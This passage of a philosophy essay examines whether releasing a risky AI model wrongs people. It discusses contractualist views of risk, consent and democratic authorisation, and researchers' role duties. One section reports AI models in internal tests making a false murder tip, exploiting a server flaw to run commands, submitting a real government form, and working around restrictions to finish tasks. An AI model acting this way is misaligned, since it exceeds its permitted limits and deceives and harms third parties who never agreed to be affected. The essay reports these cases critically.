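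*Risk Impositions, Genuine Losses, and Reparability as a Moral Constraint* (Hayenhjelm 2018) explores two versions of a principle against imposing certain risks. On the first, it is wrong to impose a risk of irreparable harm, meaning the permanent loss of a whole kind of thing. On the second, it is wrong to risk a harm that people could in principle repair, though not compensate, if it would exceed what they could realistically repair. The first version applies to human extinction, but not obviously to a single death, since other people would remain. It therefore gives extinction a special status, which most of the other proposals don't. But if the principle forbade every such risk, however unlikely the harm, it would also forbid crossing the street, which has some minute chance of starting a global catastrophe. So it needs a probability threshold too, though perhaps a very low one.

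### Justifying a risk to each person

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism offers a way to decide which risks people may impose. On this theory, an act is wrong if it is forbidden by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. People can object to a principle only on their own behalf, so many small complaints can't add up to outweigh one large one. If we can either save Ann's life or spare any number of other people a mild headache, we should save Ann. Nor can anyone reasonably reject a principle if every alternative would burden somebody else much more.

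This is fairly clear when we know what will happen. To see how it might work with risks, consider an example from Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*. A virus will kill a million children unless we give them one of three vaccines:

- Vaccine 1 saves every child but permanently paralyses one leg in each.
- Vaccine 2 gives each child a 99.9% chance of full recovery and a 0.1% chance of death, independently of the others.
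- Vaccine 3 fully protects 999,000 children and fails for 1,000 whom doctors can already identify.

If we judge by outcomes, we should choose vaccine 1. With vaccine 2, about 1,000 children will die, and each will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. Philosophers call this the ex post view. Frick holds the ex ante view, which judges by each person's prospects before the outcome is known. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out the reasoning. Count full health as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0. If Ann is one of the children, vaccine 1 is worth 8 to her, while vaccine 2 is worth

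0.999 × 10 + 0.001 × 0 = 9.99.

If Ann were the only patient and we cared only about her, we would choose vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so we can tell all of them, including the unlucky ones, that we did what was best for them given what we knew. We couldn't say this to the 1,000 identified children if we chose vaccine 3 over vaccine 1.

This is a powerful argument, but the ex post view has trouble permitting ordinary risky activities. If it is practically certain that falling aircraft parts will kill someone, that person's complaint seems to outweigh each passenger's interest in flying. Fried (2012) concludes in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?* that contractualist principles that really refuse to add up harms would rule out all action if applied to ordinary risky conduct. Endörfer defends the ex post view by pointing out that it bans an activity outright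 only if someone's death is close to certain, and that it can permit ambulances to speed if they save more people than they kill. But he accepts that perhaps we shouldn't route flights over people's homes.

Frick's view can't explain why Jeb should get $500,000 after his accident instead of 50 cents before it, because the two are worth the same to him in advance. Rüger raises a different objection, using a case in which a villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes and makes you choose whom he shoots at. One person is in an ordinary glass box and will die if shot at. The other 25 are in stronger boxes and, if shot at, will survive with permanent scars that reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box, then under contractualism you should save her. But if the boxes are opaque, each hostage has an expected well-being of 9.62 if you let the villain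 kill the person in the ordinary box and 9.52 if you don't. On Frick's view, you should then let that person die, simply because you can't see who it is.

*Intertwined Fates and Why Ex-Ante Contractualism Cannot Handle Them* (Ossenkopp 2026) traces the problem to the way people's outcomes depend on one another. The paper's example is a vaccine that will kill exactly ten unknown people who carry a certain gene and save everyone else from losing a finger. The carriers' interests conflict with everyone else's, but nobody's expected well-being reflects this.

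### One chance in a million for everyone

An AI catastrophe links people's outcomes in the opposite way. Suppose releasing a model gives each of 8 billion people a one-in-a-million chance of death. The risks might be independent, for example if the model occasionally gave fatal medical advice. Or everyone might share a single risk, so that either everyone dies or nobody does.

| | Independent risks | One shared risk |
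|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of death | One in a million | One in a million |
| Expected deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that someone dies | Practically 100% | One in a million |
| Chance that everyone dies | Practically zero | One in a million |

If the risks are independent, between 7,600 and 8,400 people will almost certainly die, whereas a shared risk will kill either nobody or all 8 billion.

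On Frick's view, we can't distinguish these releases, because each person's prospects are the same in both. If the drugs that the model helps to find would save 50,000 lives, spread evenly over the world's population, they raise each person's chance of survival by about six in a million, while the risk lowers it by one in a million. Either release is then in everyone's interest. The theory also doesn't give anyone a strong claim to protection from extinction. In *If Contractualism, Then AMF*, the research organisation Rethink Priorities explains that each individual's claim is weak because we have to discount it to reflect the small expected benefit and can't add it to other people's claims.

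Leaving the benefits aside, independent risks are, surprisingly, more objectionable on the ex post view than a shared risk with the same expected loss of 8,000 lives. With independent risks, somebody will certainly die, so those victims have a complaint at full strength. With a shared risk, everyone might die, but the chance is only one in a million, far below the near-certainty at which Endörfer would ban an activity outright. Ossenkopp's diagnosis doesn't make the shared risk look worse either, because he objects to hidden conflicts of interest, and people who will all live or all die together don't have one.

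Someone might accept these results and deny that extinction is special. Anyone who thinks the shared risk is worse needs a reason other than the expected number of deaths, which is 8,000 in both cases. Francis argues, against the most popular ex ante and ex post views, that we should sometimes prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people rather than certain harm of the same kind to a few. That would allow us to give extra weight to very large disasters.

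Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, but it is hard to turn this into a complaint that contractualists can recognise. Zameska (2025), in *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, argues that we owe justification only to actual people. Zameska thinks that, if forced to choose, you should destroy a box that has a one-in-six chance of containing a person rather than fire a revolver at someone with one of its six chambers loaded, because there may be nobody in the box to whom you owe anything. The people who would have lived after an extinction will never exist, so they seem to have no complaint. Explaining why extinction is especially bad probably requires something outside contractualism, such as the value of humanity's continuing or Hayenhjelm's idea of losing a whole kind.

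### If nothing goes wrong

The researcher's release turned out well, but it may still have wronged people. Suppose the catastrophe would have killed everyone, and the drugs save 50,000 people, spread evenly across the world.

| View | If the risk was one in a million | If the risk was one in five |
|---|---|---|
| Only the resulting harm matters | Nobody has a complaint | Nobody has a complaint |
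| Placani: aiming at harm is a wrong and a harm | Doesn't apply | Doesn't apply |
| Maheshwari and Nyholm: unchecked power over others' safety | Wrong if nobody could check the company | Wrong if nobody could check the company |
| Hayenhjelm: risking an irreparable loss | Wrong, unless the principle exempts tiny risks | Wrong |
| Frick: each person's prospects | Permissible | Wrong |

The ex post view is missing because it is unclear what it implies about a one-in-five risk. A 20% chance that anyone dies is well short of near-certainty, and the view's defenders disagree about how to discount complaints in such cases. Oberdiek would probably condemn the release at that risk, because he also judges whether a risk is permissible by asking whether anyone could reasonably reject the principle behind it.

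At a risk of one in five, Frick's verdict doesn't depend on what happened in the ten years after the release. The release cut everyone's chance of survival by 20 percentage points in return for about six chances in a million, so when the researcher approved it, she couldn't have told anyone that it was in their interest. The verdict is the same at 7%, the mean of her three colleagues' estimates.

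It is less secure if the catastrophe would kill a million people at random instead of everyone. With a one-in-five chance of catastrophe, each person's risk of death is only one in 40,000. Suppose the drugs would help 50 million patients, each of whom gains a one-in-a-thousand chance of survival. Each patient's claim to the drugs is about 40 times as strong as a healthy person's complaint about the risk. Unless complaints about being endangered count for far more than claims to be helped, Frick's view permits the release, even though the release would be expected to save 50,000 people and kill 200,000.

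Frick faces a similar problem. In one of his cases, we can either rescue a trapped miner, Jones, or spend the money on making the mine safer, which would cut every other miner's risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%. Jones has by far the strongest individual claim. But with 1,000 other miners, rescuing him would mean about 20 more deaths later. According to Rüger, Frick concedes that at some number of expected deaths we should let Jones die, and that explaining why requires principles beyond contractualism. To condemn the release that might kill a million people, he would also have to appeal to the total loss of life.

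## Consent of the people exposed

The driver in Häggström's taxi example at least asks his passengers before trying to jump the gap. If they all understood the danger and agreed, the jump might still be foolish, but he would no longer be wronging them. Surgeons rely on the same principle when they operate. If everyone exposed to the researcher's model had agreed to the risk, it would matter much less that some of them had poor prospects under the release. If nobody asked them, they may have a complaint even when the release was in their interest.

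Consent seems a natural basis for the deployment norm, which protects people who have not chosen to take the risk. But it is hard to say how billions of people could consent to it.

### What medical research requires

In 1947, American judges at Nuremberg gave their judgment on doctors who had experimented on concentration camp prisoners. The ten rules it set out became known as *The Nuremberg Code*. The first makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". The subject must be free from force and deceit, and must know what the experiment is for, how the doctors will carry it out and what hazards to expect. Everyone who "initiates, directs or engages in the experiment" has a personal duty to check the quality of this consent, so a junior doctor can't leave it to her professor. A similar rule for AI would bind the tester who signs the safety evaluation as well as the chief executive.

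Consent isn't enough under the Code. Doctors may not run an experiment if they already have reason to believe it will kill or disable someone, except perhaps when they are also subjects. The risk must also be in proportion to the humanitarian importance of the problem. The Code gives no figure for either limit, so a researcher would still have to judge how much risk is too much, even with everyone's consent.

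*The Belmont Report*, which a US national commission issued in 1979, divides valid consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. The commission suggested telling subjects whatever a "reasonable volunteer" would want to know, which may be more than a patient needs, since a volunteer takes on risks that her own care doesn't require. Researchers must also make sure that subjects understand the information, and this duty grows with the risk. Consent is voluntary only if nobody obtained it through threats or an excessive reward. Subjects may withdraw at any time.

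These rules give great power to people who know little medicine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* points out that a single patient can veto a treatment that many expert physicians want to give her. The doctors may know the risk much better than she does, but it is her life, and she can decide whether the risk is worth taking. She can refuse even a very safe operation. So if consent is necessary, the researcher can't justify the release merely by showing that her most optimistic colleague was right about the probability.

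The model's customers chose to use it, and they may have accepted the risk that it will give them bad advice, although clicking "I agree" under terms they haven't read would fail the commission's test of comprehension. The catastrophe would also kill their neighbours, who haven't agreed to anything.

### Releasing a technology as an experiment

Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger's textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, first published in 1983, treats engineering as a kind of social experiment, because engineers work with incomplete knowledge and learn how a product behaves partly by letting people use it. Martin and Schinzinger concluded that engineers, like medical researchers, need the informed consent of the people affected.

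Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, calls a technology experimental if people have little experience of operating it. *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2016), a philosophy blog, illustrates the issue with the iPhone, which Apple sold without anything like the decade of trials that a new cancer drug would have needed. A new bridge of a familiar design isn't experimental, so an engineer who approves one isn't experimenting on the drivers. Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles, was experimental, and by the same test a researcher who releases a new kind of AI model is experimenting on the public.

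Medical researchers need consent because they expose people to risks, and a risk is no smaller when nobody plans to learn anything from it. It therefore does little to help a company to object that it launches products to sell them and not to learn from them. *The Belmont Report* gives this objection some support, since it defines research as an activity designed to test a hypothesis and contribute to general knowledge, and expressly declines to make policy for "social experimentation".

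Van de Poel doesn't think that individual consent can do for technology what it does for medicine. He went through the Nuremberg Code and two later sets of rules for research on human subjects, sorted their requirements under four principles (avoiding harm, doing good, respecting autonomy and justice), and then rewrote them for technology. This produced 16 conditions. How far a release can meet them depends on its form, as six of them show:

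| Condition | Release through the company's servers | Release of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Someone monitors the effects | The company can | Very hard once people run their own copies |
| Someone can stop the experiment | The company can withdraw the model | Nobody can |
| The scale increases gradually | The company can limit the number of users | Copies can spread at once |
| A democratically legitimate body approves | Only if there is a procedure for it | Only if there is a procedure for it |
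| Subjects can withdraw | Users can, bystanders can't | Users can, bystanders can't |
| Harm is reversible, or victims receive compensation | Not if they are dead | Not if they are dead |

Van de Poel says each condition creates an obligation that stronger moral reasons can override, so a release that fails to meet one isn't automatically wrong.

Several of van de Poel's conditions reflect his preference for introducing technology step by step. By the time people know a technology's effects, it may be too entrenched to change, and small trials let them learn while changes are still easy. This works well for a fault that shows up among the first thousand users, but not for a model that could behave well through every small trial and then cause a catastrophe at full scale, because nobody could learn from that mistake. Van de Poel warns that dramatic but very unlikely scenarios, such as tiny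 self-copying robots consuming the planet, can draw attention away from more important problems. That warning would be a fair reply to a colleague worried about a one-in-a-million risk, but not to one who puts the risk at one in five.

### Hansson's dilemma

Hansson (2006), in *Informed Consent Out of Context*, argues that informed consent suits patients, whom doctors deal with one at a time, but fails when a decision affects a whole group. Giving everyone affected a veto would stop almost every large project. Without a veto, the procedure "leaves individuals without the right to opt out" (quoted in Häggström), and Hansson thinks it inappropriate to call that informed consent.

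Suppose a new airport would affect 10,000 residents, each of whom independently has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to it. The chance that they all agree is

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. For 8 billion people to have an even chance of agreeing unanimously, each could have a chance of refusing of no more than about one in 11.5 billion. Residents who like the airport may also refuse in order to get paid. If it would bring in $10 million more than it costs, payments averaging $1,000 would use up the whole gain, and each resident could threaten to block the project for more.

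Medicine avoids this problem because one patient's refusal leaves other patients free to accept. A veto over the researcher's release would let one person deny the new drugs to everybody. It would therefore be a much greater power than a patient's right to refuse, even though both protect a person from a risk she hasn't accepted.

People don't normally need anyone's permission to refrain from endangering others. This weakens a reply that defenders of the release might make, that patients who will die without the drugs haven't consented to a refusal either. The patients have a claim to help, perhaps a strong one, but that doesn't give them a veto over a refusal, and they can't waive other people's objections to being put at risk.

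Consent can't be necessary for risks as small as those of careful driving, so a norm based on consent still needs a threshold, though for a different purpose. It sets the level of risk above which a researcher has to ask the people exposed before going ahead.

Hansson has two further objections. The first is that nobody can identify the affected group precisely, which is a serious problem for an airport but hardly for a catastrophe that could kill anyone on Earth. The second, that consent only lets people accept or reject a proposal somebody else has written, applies strongly to the release. Offering the model only to vetted chemists might give people most of the medical benefits with much less danger, but a yes-or-no question about public release wouldn't let them choose that.

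### Consent by a group

Martin and Schinzinger proposed a substitute for individual consent because engineers often can't identify everyone affected. Engineers would publicise the information a rational person would need, in understandable language, and then obtain consent from a group that represents many people with similar interests and exposure to the risk. Van de Poel finds it unclear whether the representatives must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity may be too strict, but he doubts that a majority's agreement would still be informed consent.

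Such a procedure gives collective consent, which binds members of the group who disagree. In *Collective informed consent and decision power*, Jukka Varelius (2009) argues that consent with a veto can have some uses at the collective level, against the objection that consent doesn't belong in collective decisions because it involves a veto. One plausible use is to give the veto to the group as a whole. In 2002, for example, the Navajo Nation imposed a moratorium on genetic research within its jurisdiction, which applied even when a family was willing to take part.

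That arrangement works because the Navajo Nation already has institutions that decide for its members, and because scientists it refuses can work elsewhere. Humanity as a whole has no comparable institutions, and research that risks a global catastrophe exposes everyone to that risk wherever it is done.

In *Consenting to Geoengineering*, a paper on plans to alter the climate deliberately, Pak-Hang Wong notes that group consent remains controversial, partly because it is unclear what justifies it. People who lose a vote usually have reason to accept the result because they had a fair say and may win next time. Suppose 60% of the world's people voted to accept the model. The other 3.2 billion would then face the risk against their will. If nothing went wrong, they could campaign for stricter limits on later models, but an extinction would rule out any later vote. So the usual case for majority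 rule is weakest when the risk is extinction. Requiring a 90% majority would help, but it would still override up to 800 million people.

### Consent that people never actually gave

Häggström thinks geoengineering may be the closest analogy to deploying AI with superhuman abilities, because both could have enormous effects on nearly everyone. Wong distinguishes three kinds of consent that might justify geoengineering. One is explicit consent, the kind a patient gives. He thinks it would be practically impossible to get explicit consent from everyone affected, and points out that such consent couldn't be voluntary if nobody could opt out.

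The second kind is implied consent, where we infer what people accept from how they behave in similar situations. If someone drives to work every day, she seems to accept a certain chance of dying, so perhaps it is acceptable for a new technology to expose her to the same chance. Wong objects that this needs an objective way to compare risks, and that it assumes people's values carry over from one area of life to another. The driver chose to drive, gets to work faster because of it and can stop next week. None of this is true of someone exposed to an AI catastrophe. The method also gives power to the experts who decide which risks are comparable, when the point of asking for consent was to let the people at risk decide.

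Hypothetical consent is what people would agree to under suitable conditions, for instance if they were fully rational and bargained as equals. Surgeons rely on something similar when they operate on unconscious patients. But the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, whom Wong cites, argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical agreement is not an agreement at all, not even a weak one. Suppose you would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, but on Tuesday you learn that it is a masterpiece. The buyer can't now insist that you sell it for $100 just because you would have accepted that price on Monday.

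Wong also worries that hypothetical consent may be redundant. If people would agree to a release because it raises everyone's chance of survival, then that improvement justifies the release, and we could have appealed to it directly. The researcher would again be relying on the arguments about each person's prospects, without anyone's actual consent.

Wong argues that the kind of consent people favour depends partly on the sort of democracy they believe in. Those who think legitimate decisions require everyone's participation will tend to want explicit consent, while those who think elected representatives should decide may accept hypothetical consent to the institutions. He is right that the failure of explicit consent doesn't automatically make a project illegitimate. But a government with the right to decide about the release might still decide wrongly, and Wong deliberately concentrates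 on legitimacy, mostly leaving aside whether exposing each individual to the risk is justified.

Pacaol and Tumulak (2026) hold in *Earned Consent* that the consent of states and citizens to solar geoengineering isn't absolute, and that others can override their refusal. This is most plausible when doing nothing would also be disastrous for the people who refuse, as it might be in a worsening climate crisis. It is much less plausible for a company that wants to release a useful model this month instead of next year.

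### Democratic authorisation

Häggström accepts that informed consent fits large engineering projects badly, but he thinks AI companies still need "democratically legitimate collective consent" from the population at large. His case rests partly on the risk of extinction, but he also expects the companies' plans to cause havoc in every part of the labour market and transform society even if they succeed. He thinks it unjust to do that to people without a clear democratic decision. He calls for elections in which AI risk is central to the campaign and voters are well informed about it. In August 2025 he thought neither condition was met.

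Democratic authorisation could also settle questions that facts about harm leave open, such as where to set the acceptable-risk threshold and how to divide the total risk among companies. The researcher would then have an answer that she hadn't picked for herself. A legislature could set the rules and have a regulator apply them to each model, as most countries do for new medicines.

Elections are a crude way to obtain such a decision, though, since people vote on taxes, health care and AI with the same ballot. A referendum would separate the issues but might not leave voters better informed. Before Ireland's 2018 referendum on abortion, an assembly of 99 randomly selected citizens spent several weekends hearing evidence and debating the options. Members of a similar assembly on AI couldn't learn the true risk of a release, because experts disagree about it, but they could learn how much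 the experts disagree and why. Patients who join the first human trial of a drug also consent to a danger that nobody can measure exactly.

If no public body has authorised a release like the researcher's, then on Häggström's view the company lacks authorisation it needs, even if the researcher is careful and estimates the risk to be below her own threshold. But authorisation wouldn't be enough if she had good evidence that the risk was one in five, just as a signed consent form doesn't permit a doctor to carry out an experiment that the Nuremberg Code forbids.

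### People who have no vote

The United States has about 4% of the world's population. Even if every American voted for a release by an American company, the other 96% would have no say, although a catastrophe could kill them just as easily.

One answer is to let states vote. The Breakthrough Institute's *Geoengineering Justice* imagines, partly from the perspective of developing countries, a coalition that would start geoengineering only if rich countries broke their promises and a majority of participating states approved. It admits that the idea is fanciful. If each state had one vote, the less populous half of the world's countries, which contain well under a tenth of its population, could also approve a release that governments representing more than nine tenths of humanity opposed. Weighting votes by population would prevent this, but many governments don't represent their own citizens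 well enough to consent for them.

Children make up almost a third of humanity. Under *The Belmont Report*, when subjects can't decide for themselves, researchers should ask permission from whoever is most likely to understand their situation and act in their interest. Researchers should also respect the subjects' own objections, unless the research offers a therapy that isn't available elsewhere. Parents could perhaps accept a small risk from AI on behalf of a sick child whom the new drugs would help, but it is harder to see how they could accept a large risk for a healthy child. The report also describes a dispute over whether research is ever permissible when it poses more than a minimal risk to children and has no prospect of directly benefiting them.

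Future people can't consent, so requiring their consent would forbid every decision with lasting effects, including a decision to do nothing about climate change. In *Genetic Engineering and the Consent of Future Persons*, Gunderson (2008) says that the debate about whether future generations consent, or can be presumed to consent, to inherited genetic changes is confused, and concludes that the principle of informed consent gives no reason to restrict them. The same seems true of AI. If a release would leave later generations permanently worse off, that is a strong objection to it, but one based on their interests rather than their consent. Someone could represent those interests when the decision is made, as a guardian does for a child, without pretending that future people have agreed.

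### The demand for public support

A prominent political demand now includes consent, or something close to it. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until most scientists agree that developers will build it safely and keep it under control, and until the plan has "strong public buy-in". Zvi Mowshowitz, in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, counted 32,214 signatures soon after publication. The signatories included AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and political figures as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice.

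The second condition is separate from the first, so the prohibition would remain if scientists agreed that superintelligence would be safe but the public still didn't want it, much as a patient may refuse an operation that all her doctors recommend. But "buy-in" is vaguer than consent. The signatories don't specify which public has to agree, who counts as part of it or how large a majority is needed. The statement also wouldn't stop the researcher from releasing her model unless doing so might plausibly create superintelligence.

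Dean Ball, who had recently worked on AI policy at the White House, called the statement counterproductive. According to Mowshowitz, Ball argued that stopping superintelligence everywhere would require a global organisation with essentially unchecked power, which could be worse than the danger it was meant to prevent. Ball also couldn't see how existing research could continue under a rule that prohibited superintelligence until someone had shown it to be safe. The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the institute, replied that people rightly demanded a ban on child labour before anyone had defined "child" or "labour". Ball answered that restrictions on child labour are far easier to put into practice. He is right, and the difficulty matters particularly for public support, because a ban could last indefinitely if nobody knows how to test whether the condition for lifting it has been met.

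A reader of Mowshowitz's post doubted that any technology had ever met the two conditions, and mentioned the printing press, cars and television. This is a good objection to requiring public support for technology in general, because new inventions often alarm people at first and many that we now value would have failed an early vote. But none of those examples could plausibly have killed everyone. People could watch what happened with the first cars, demand speed limits, and change their minds if cars turned out better or worse than they expected.

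Supporters of the statement can point to polls. According to Mowshowitz, the institute's own polling found 64% in agreement and 5% in favour of the status quo. The poll covered about 2,000 American adults, and the 64% included both those who wanted superhuman AI to wait until it was proven safe and controllable and those who thought nobody should ever develop it. In spring 2025, Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults to choose between two priorities for the government. About 80% wanted it to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed AI development, while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules.

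Samples of this size can measure American opinion to within two or three percentage points, but a poll isn't consent. Even if 95% of patients tell a pollster they would accept an operation, a surgeon still has to ask each patient before operating. Respondents to these polls weren't giving anyone permission and had little time to learn about the subject, and neither poll covered other countries. These questions also didn't measure how much risk people would accept in return for a benefit such as new drugs.

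Polls are better evidence against consent than for it. A company that claims the public has tacitly accepted its plans has to explain why most people tell pollsters they haven't. But a poll showing 64% in favour of a release wouldn't entitle the company to expose the other 36% to its risks.

### Outsiders whom a company could have asked

AI companies already affect outsiders without asking them, even before a release. On 9 October 2026 Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on other organisations' systems. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that some of these systems belonged to federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic said the cases it had found "had minimal real-world impact".

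In July, a model performing example tasks on randomly selected web pages reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. It filled in the tip form, claiming to have seen someone near the scene who matched the description. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* adds that the page hadn't described any suspect. In another test, a model found a flaw in a university's server and used it to run commands there. Another submitted a real government form after losing access to the practice copy.

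The false tip did little damage, because the police system flagged it as spam and no homicide investigator received it. Anthropic discovered it in September and told the police in October. In a statement quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the police called the delay "unacceptable" and objected to incidents that affect city systems "without the city's knowledge". Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or submit anything destructive, but hadn't prohibited it from submitting forms.

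The owner of a public website implicitly agrees to have visitors, and the owner of a police tip page implicitly agrees to receive information from strangers. This implied consent is hard to extend to an invented witness, or to commands run through a security flaw. Anthropic could also have asked for explicit consent. The city was easy to identify, and if it had said no, Anthropic could have tested the model on another site or on a copy. Giving each website owner a veto wouldn't have stopped the research, so Hansson's dilemma doesn't excuse the company's failure to ask.

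Anthropic has since cut off live internet access in all its internal evaluations, and Ghaffary reports that the Trump administration now requires AI companies to notify affected parties. Notification lets people repair the damage, but only after they have been exposed to it. Asking for consent first becomes much harder after a release, when customers may send a model to millions of sites the company has never heard of. Site owners could still post standard notices listing what AI systems should leave alone. These would work only if models followed them, and in several of the October cases the models worked around a restriction when they couldn't finish a task.

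## Duties that come with a professional role

Suppose the researcher's model is going to be released, and nobody will ask the people it puts at risk whether they accept that risk. A stranger who overheard her colleagues discussing this on a train would have some reason to warn someone, but most people would expect much more of the researcher because the release is her job.

A role obligation is a duty someone has because of a position they hold, such as doctor or engineer. A lifeguard has to watch the water, while the sunbather next to her may read a novel. Neither has endangered the swimmers, so a duty not to endanger people can't explain the difference. If AI researchers have a role obligation to protect the public, the deployment norm could require more of them than ordinary morality requires of everyone.

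### How a role can create a duty

The simplest explanation of why a professional role carries duties is that people agree to them when they take the job. The philosopher Michael Hardimon argued in "Role Obligations" (1994) that this picture is distorted. *External Justifications and Institutional Roles* (Simmons, 2000) reports that Hardimon thinks a role obligation takes its content from the role's function and its moral force from the role itself. Hardimon's examples of roles include bus driver and citizen, but also sister, which is not a role people acquire by agreement.

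Not every role can create duties, or a burglar's lookout would have a moral duty to watch for the police. Hardimon's test is whether a role is acceptable on reflection, meaning that a person who steps back from it would judge that people ought to occupy it. Enjoying the role isn't enough. Someone who identifies with an acceptable role treats its norms as reasons. For example, a judge who identifies with her role sees being a judge as a reason to refuse a bribe, without having to consult her contract.

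Simmons defends a version of the view, which Hardimon rejects, that people acquire role obligations by freely taking them on. The disagreement matters less for AI researchers than for sisters, because researchers choose their role. But the two views could lead to different duties. On Simmons's view, a researcher's duties depend on what she agreed to, and her contract probably requires her to follow company policy and doesn't mention the public. On Hardimon's view, they depend on the function of her role. If that function is to build capable models, she should build them well. If it is to build models that people can safely live with, she should also protect the public. AI researchers still disagree about their function, which is less obvious than a lifeguard's.

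Sciaraffa argues that people who identify with a role have a strong reason to do what it requires, because doing so gives their lives meaning and expresses their own choices. Combined with fairness to others in the same practice, this reason can ground a moral duty. But a researcher who thinks of herself purely as a discoverer may not identify with a duty of care, even though she may be the person who most needs one.

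Companies also impose their own demands. Collins, in *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations*, describes a financial adviser who can pass her probation only by steering clients into risky investments that are bad for them. She seems to face a choice between her role and morality. Collins argues that a role's fundamental demands often require people to challenge the demands that others impose on it, so even whistleblowing can be part of doing the job. Similarly, a researcher whose manager wants a release approved by Friday could reply that he employs her to stop dangerous releases. Collins traces role obligations to the organisation's purposes, so this reply is much stronger at a company that professes to put safety first than at one whose only aim is profit. The researcher would have a firmer basis for her reply if her role carried the same obligations at every company.

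Moreau, in *Morality and Role Obligations*, observes that some duties are so central to a role that nobody can deny them and still keep the role. When King Lear disinherits Cordelia, he says, "We have no such daughter," rather than claiming that he is still her father but owes her nothing. An engineer who knowingly approves an unsafe bridge has failed as an engineer in much the same way. It is doubtful that AI researchers have such a role yet, because many people would still regard someone who recklessly released a model as an AI researcher, and perhaps as a brilliant one.

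### Special permissions and added duties

Professionals often claim that their work exempts them from rules that bind other people. Goldman (1980), in *The moral foundations of professional ethics*, asked whether professionals need special principles or should follow the same ones as everyone else. He called a role "strongly differentiated" if it requires people to give some value more weight than that value would deserve elsewhere. For example, a defence lawyer may try to discredit a witness she believes is honest, because she puts her client's interests first.

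Willard (1985), in *How to Make 'Professional Ethics' Ethics*, sets out Goldman's test for when a profession's special norms can override other moral claims. The profession must serve a value that society vitally needs, the value must be unattainable without the special norm, and attaining it must outweigh the moral harm involved. Goldman concluded that judges, prosecutors and police officers pass, while lawyers in general, doctors and business managers don't. A judge, for instance, has to apply some laws she dislikes, because otherwise nobody could rely on the courts. On his view, doctors may still have extra duties to their patients, but their concern for health doesn't entitle them to override other moral claims, for example by lying to a patient for her own good.

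An AI researcher who says that her job is to get products out and that safety is another department's concern gives strangers' lives less weight than an ordinary person should. Her defense seems to fail Goldman's test, because society can have useful AI without excusing researchers from caring whether it kills people.

The deployment norm instead gives safety extra weight. It may also make the role strongly differentiated, since it would forbid the researcher from giving her career and her company's future the weight that ordinary morality might allow. The moral burden would fall on her and on patients who have to wait longer for new drugs. This extra strictness might be unnecessary if a competent regulator already checked every release, but without one the norm is much more likely to be justified.

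In *Ethics for Adversaries*, Applbaum (2000) makes a more radical objection to professional exemptions. He argues that roles "ordinarily cannot mint moral permissions" to do what would otherwise be wrong. He imagines a country called Badland, where everyone cheats, manipulates and poisons other people for personal gain. In neighbouring Roland, people do the same things to one another on behalf of clients and are proud of being dutiful, but their victims are no better off.

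The professionals in Roland can't defend themselves by saying that they promised to serve their clients, since a contract killer could say the same. Renaming the act doesn't help either. A lawyer who deliberately gives a jury a false belief has still deceived them, even if her profession calls it zealous advocacy. Applbaum's main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI, then executed him, and later executed members of each faction that lost power in the Revolution. Sanson could have defended himself much as modern professionals do, by pointing to the duties of his office.

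This objection supports the deployment norm. If a researcher would wrong the public by releasing the model for herself, she would still wrong them by releasing it for her employer.

Applbaum's objection has much less force against added duties of care. Von Eschenbach (2023) asks how ordinary morality could justify its own violation, as it would have to if it were the basis of professional permissions. An added duty doesn't raise this problem. Ordinary morality already allows a sunbather to watch the water, so a lifeguard who is required to watch it isn't required to do anything wrong. The same is true of a duty to withhold a product, since people may normally decline to release one.

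But Applbaum also holds that the rules of a role have no moral content merely because they are its rules. A role can therefore "demand too little", since a person may never have acquired a moral obligation to follow even good rules. Adding "must refuse dangerous releases" to every AI researcher's job description wouldn't by itself give any of them a moral duty to refuse. Some added duties would also require permission to do things that are normally wrong. If a researcher had to warn the public by publishing confidential test results, she would break a promise to her employer. Her role alone couldn't excuse that, so she would have to show that the danger justified it.

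### Knowledge, control and reliance

What might give AI researchers a special duty is the position their work puts them in:

1. AI researchers know much more than outsiders about the dangers of the systems they build.
2. They control whether those systems reach the public.
3. The public has to rely on them, because it can neither check the systems nor avoid the dangers.
4. People who understand and control a danger from which others can't protect themselves have a special duty to protect them.
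5. So AI researchers have a special duty not to release systems that put others at serious risk.

The claim about knowledge is weaker for AI researchers than for doctors. A surgeon can usually say how many patients die in a routine operation, whereas the best-informed AI researchers give risk estimates that differ by a factor of 200,000. Mittelstadt (2019), in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI*, notes that often no single person fully understands a system or can predict how it will behave. Sharma (2025), in *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, cites a finding that only about a third of developers know how to test AI systems properly.

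Researchers know things that outsiders don't, such as which tests the team skipped, what went wrong in the tests it ran and how little a good result proves. This knowledge is enough to support a duty to warn people about a danger, but a duty to prevent the danger also requires some control over it.

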